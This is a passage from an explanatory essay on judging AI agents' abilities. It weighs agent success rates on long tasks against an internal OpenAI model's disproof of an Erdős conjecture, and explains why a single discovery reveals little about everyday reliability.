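Impossible tasks, an objection that Naam also discusses, could explain more of it. If an agent can't complete 15% of real requests because, for example, it lacks access to a file, it must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Perhaps only very short tasks are that easy. Agents can complete longer tasks at a lower success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents can evidently do a good deal of long work, but not reliably enough for people to stop checking it.

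OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also found that the agents the company uses internally were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. The company expects research as a whole to speed up less than these gains would imply, because many other bottlenecks slow research down.

### Mathematical discoveries as evidence

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, but the model proved that it grows faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. AI has since settled other famous problems.

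Most ways to inflate a benchmark score can't produce a result like this. The model could not have memorised or looked up the solution, because nobody had one. There were no hidden tests to satisfy, and the harness and effort setting don't affect whether a proof is valid. Mathematicians had tried to solve the problem for 80 years, so it was hard. The disproof is strong evidence that the best systems can do original mathematics.

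It says much less about how often they succeed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any one open problem, and a company tries it on 500. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993.

A company whose model fails 99% of the time would almost certainly still have a discovery to announce if it tried enough problems. To estimate the success rate, outsiders need to know how many problems the company tried and how much computation it used. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős could provide such a rate because it gives every model the same problems and budget. A result from an internal model also doesn't show what customers can get from a released one.

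Failed attempts also do unusually little harm in mathematics, because a mathematician or a proof checker can discard a thousand bad proofs and keep the good one. An office worker who asks for a contract summary usually gets one answer and may not notice a mistake in it. Peak ability and everyday reliability can differ widely even within one company's research. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models.
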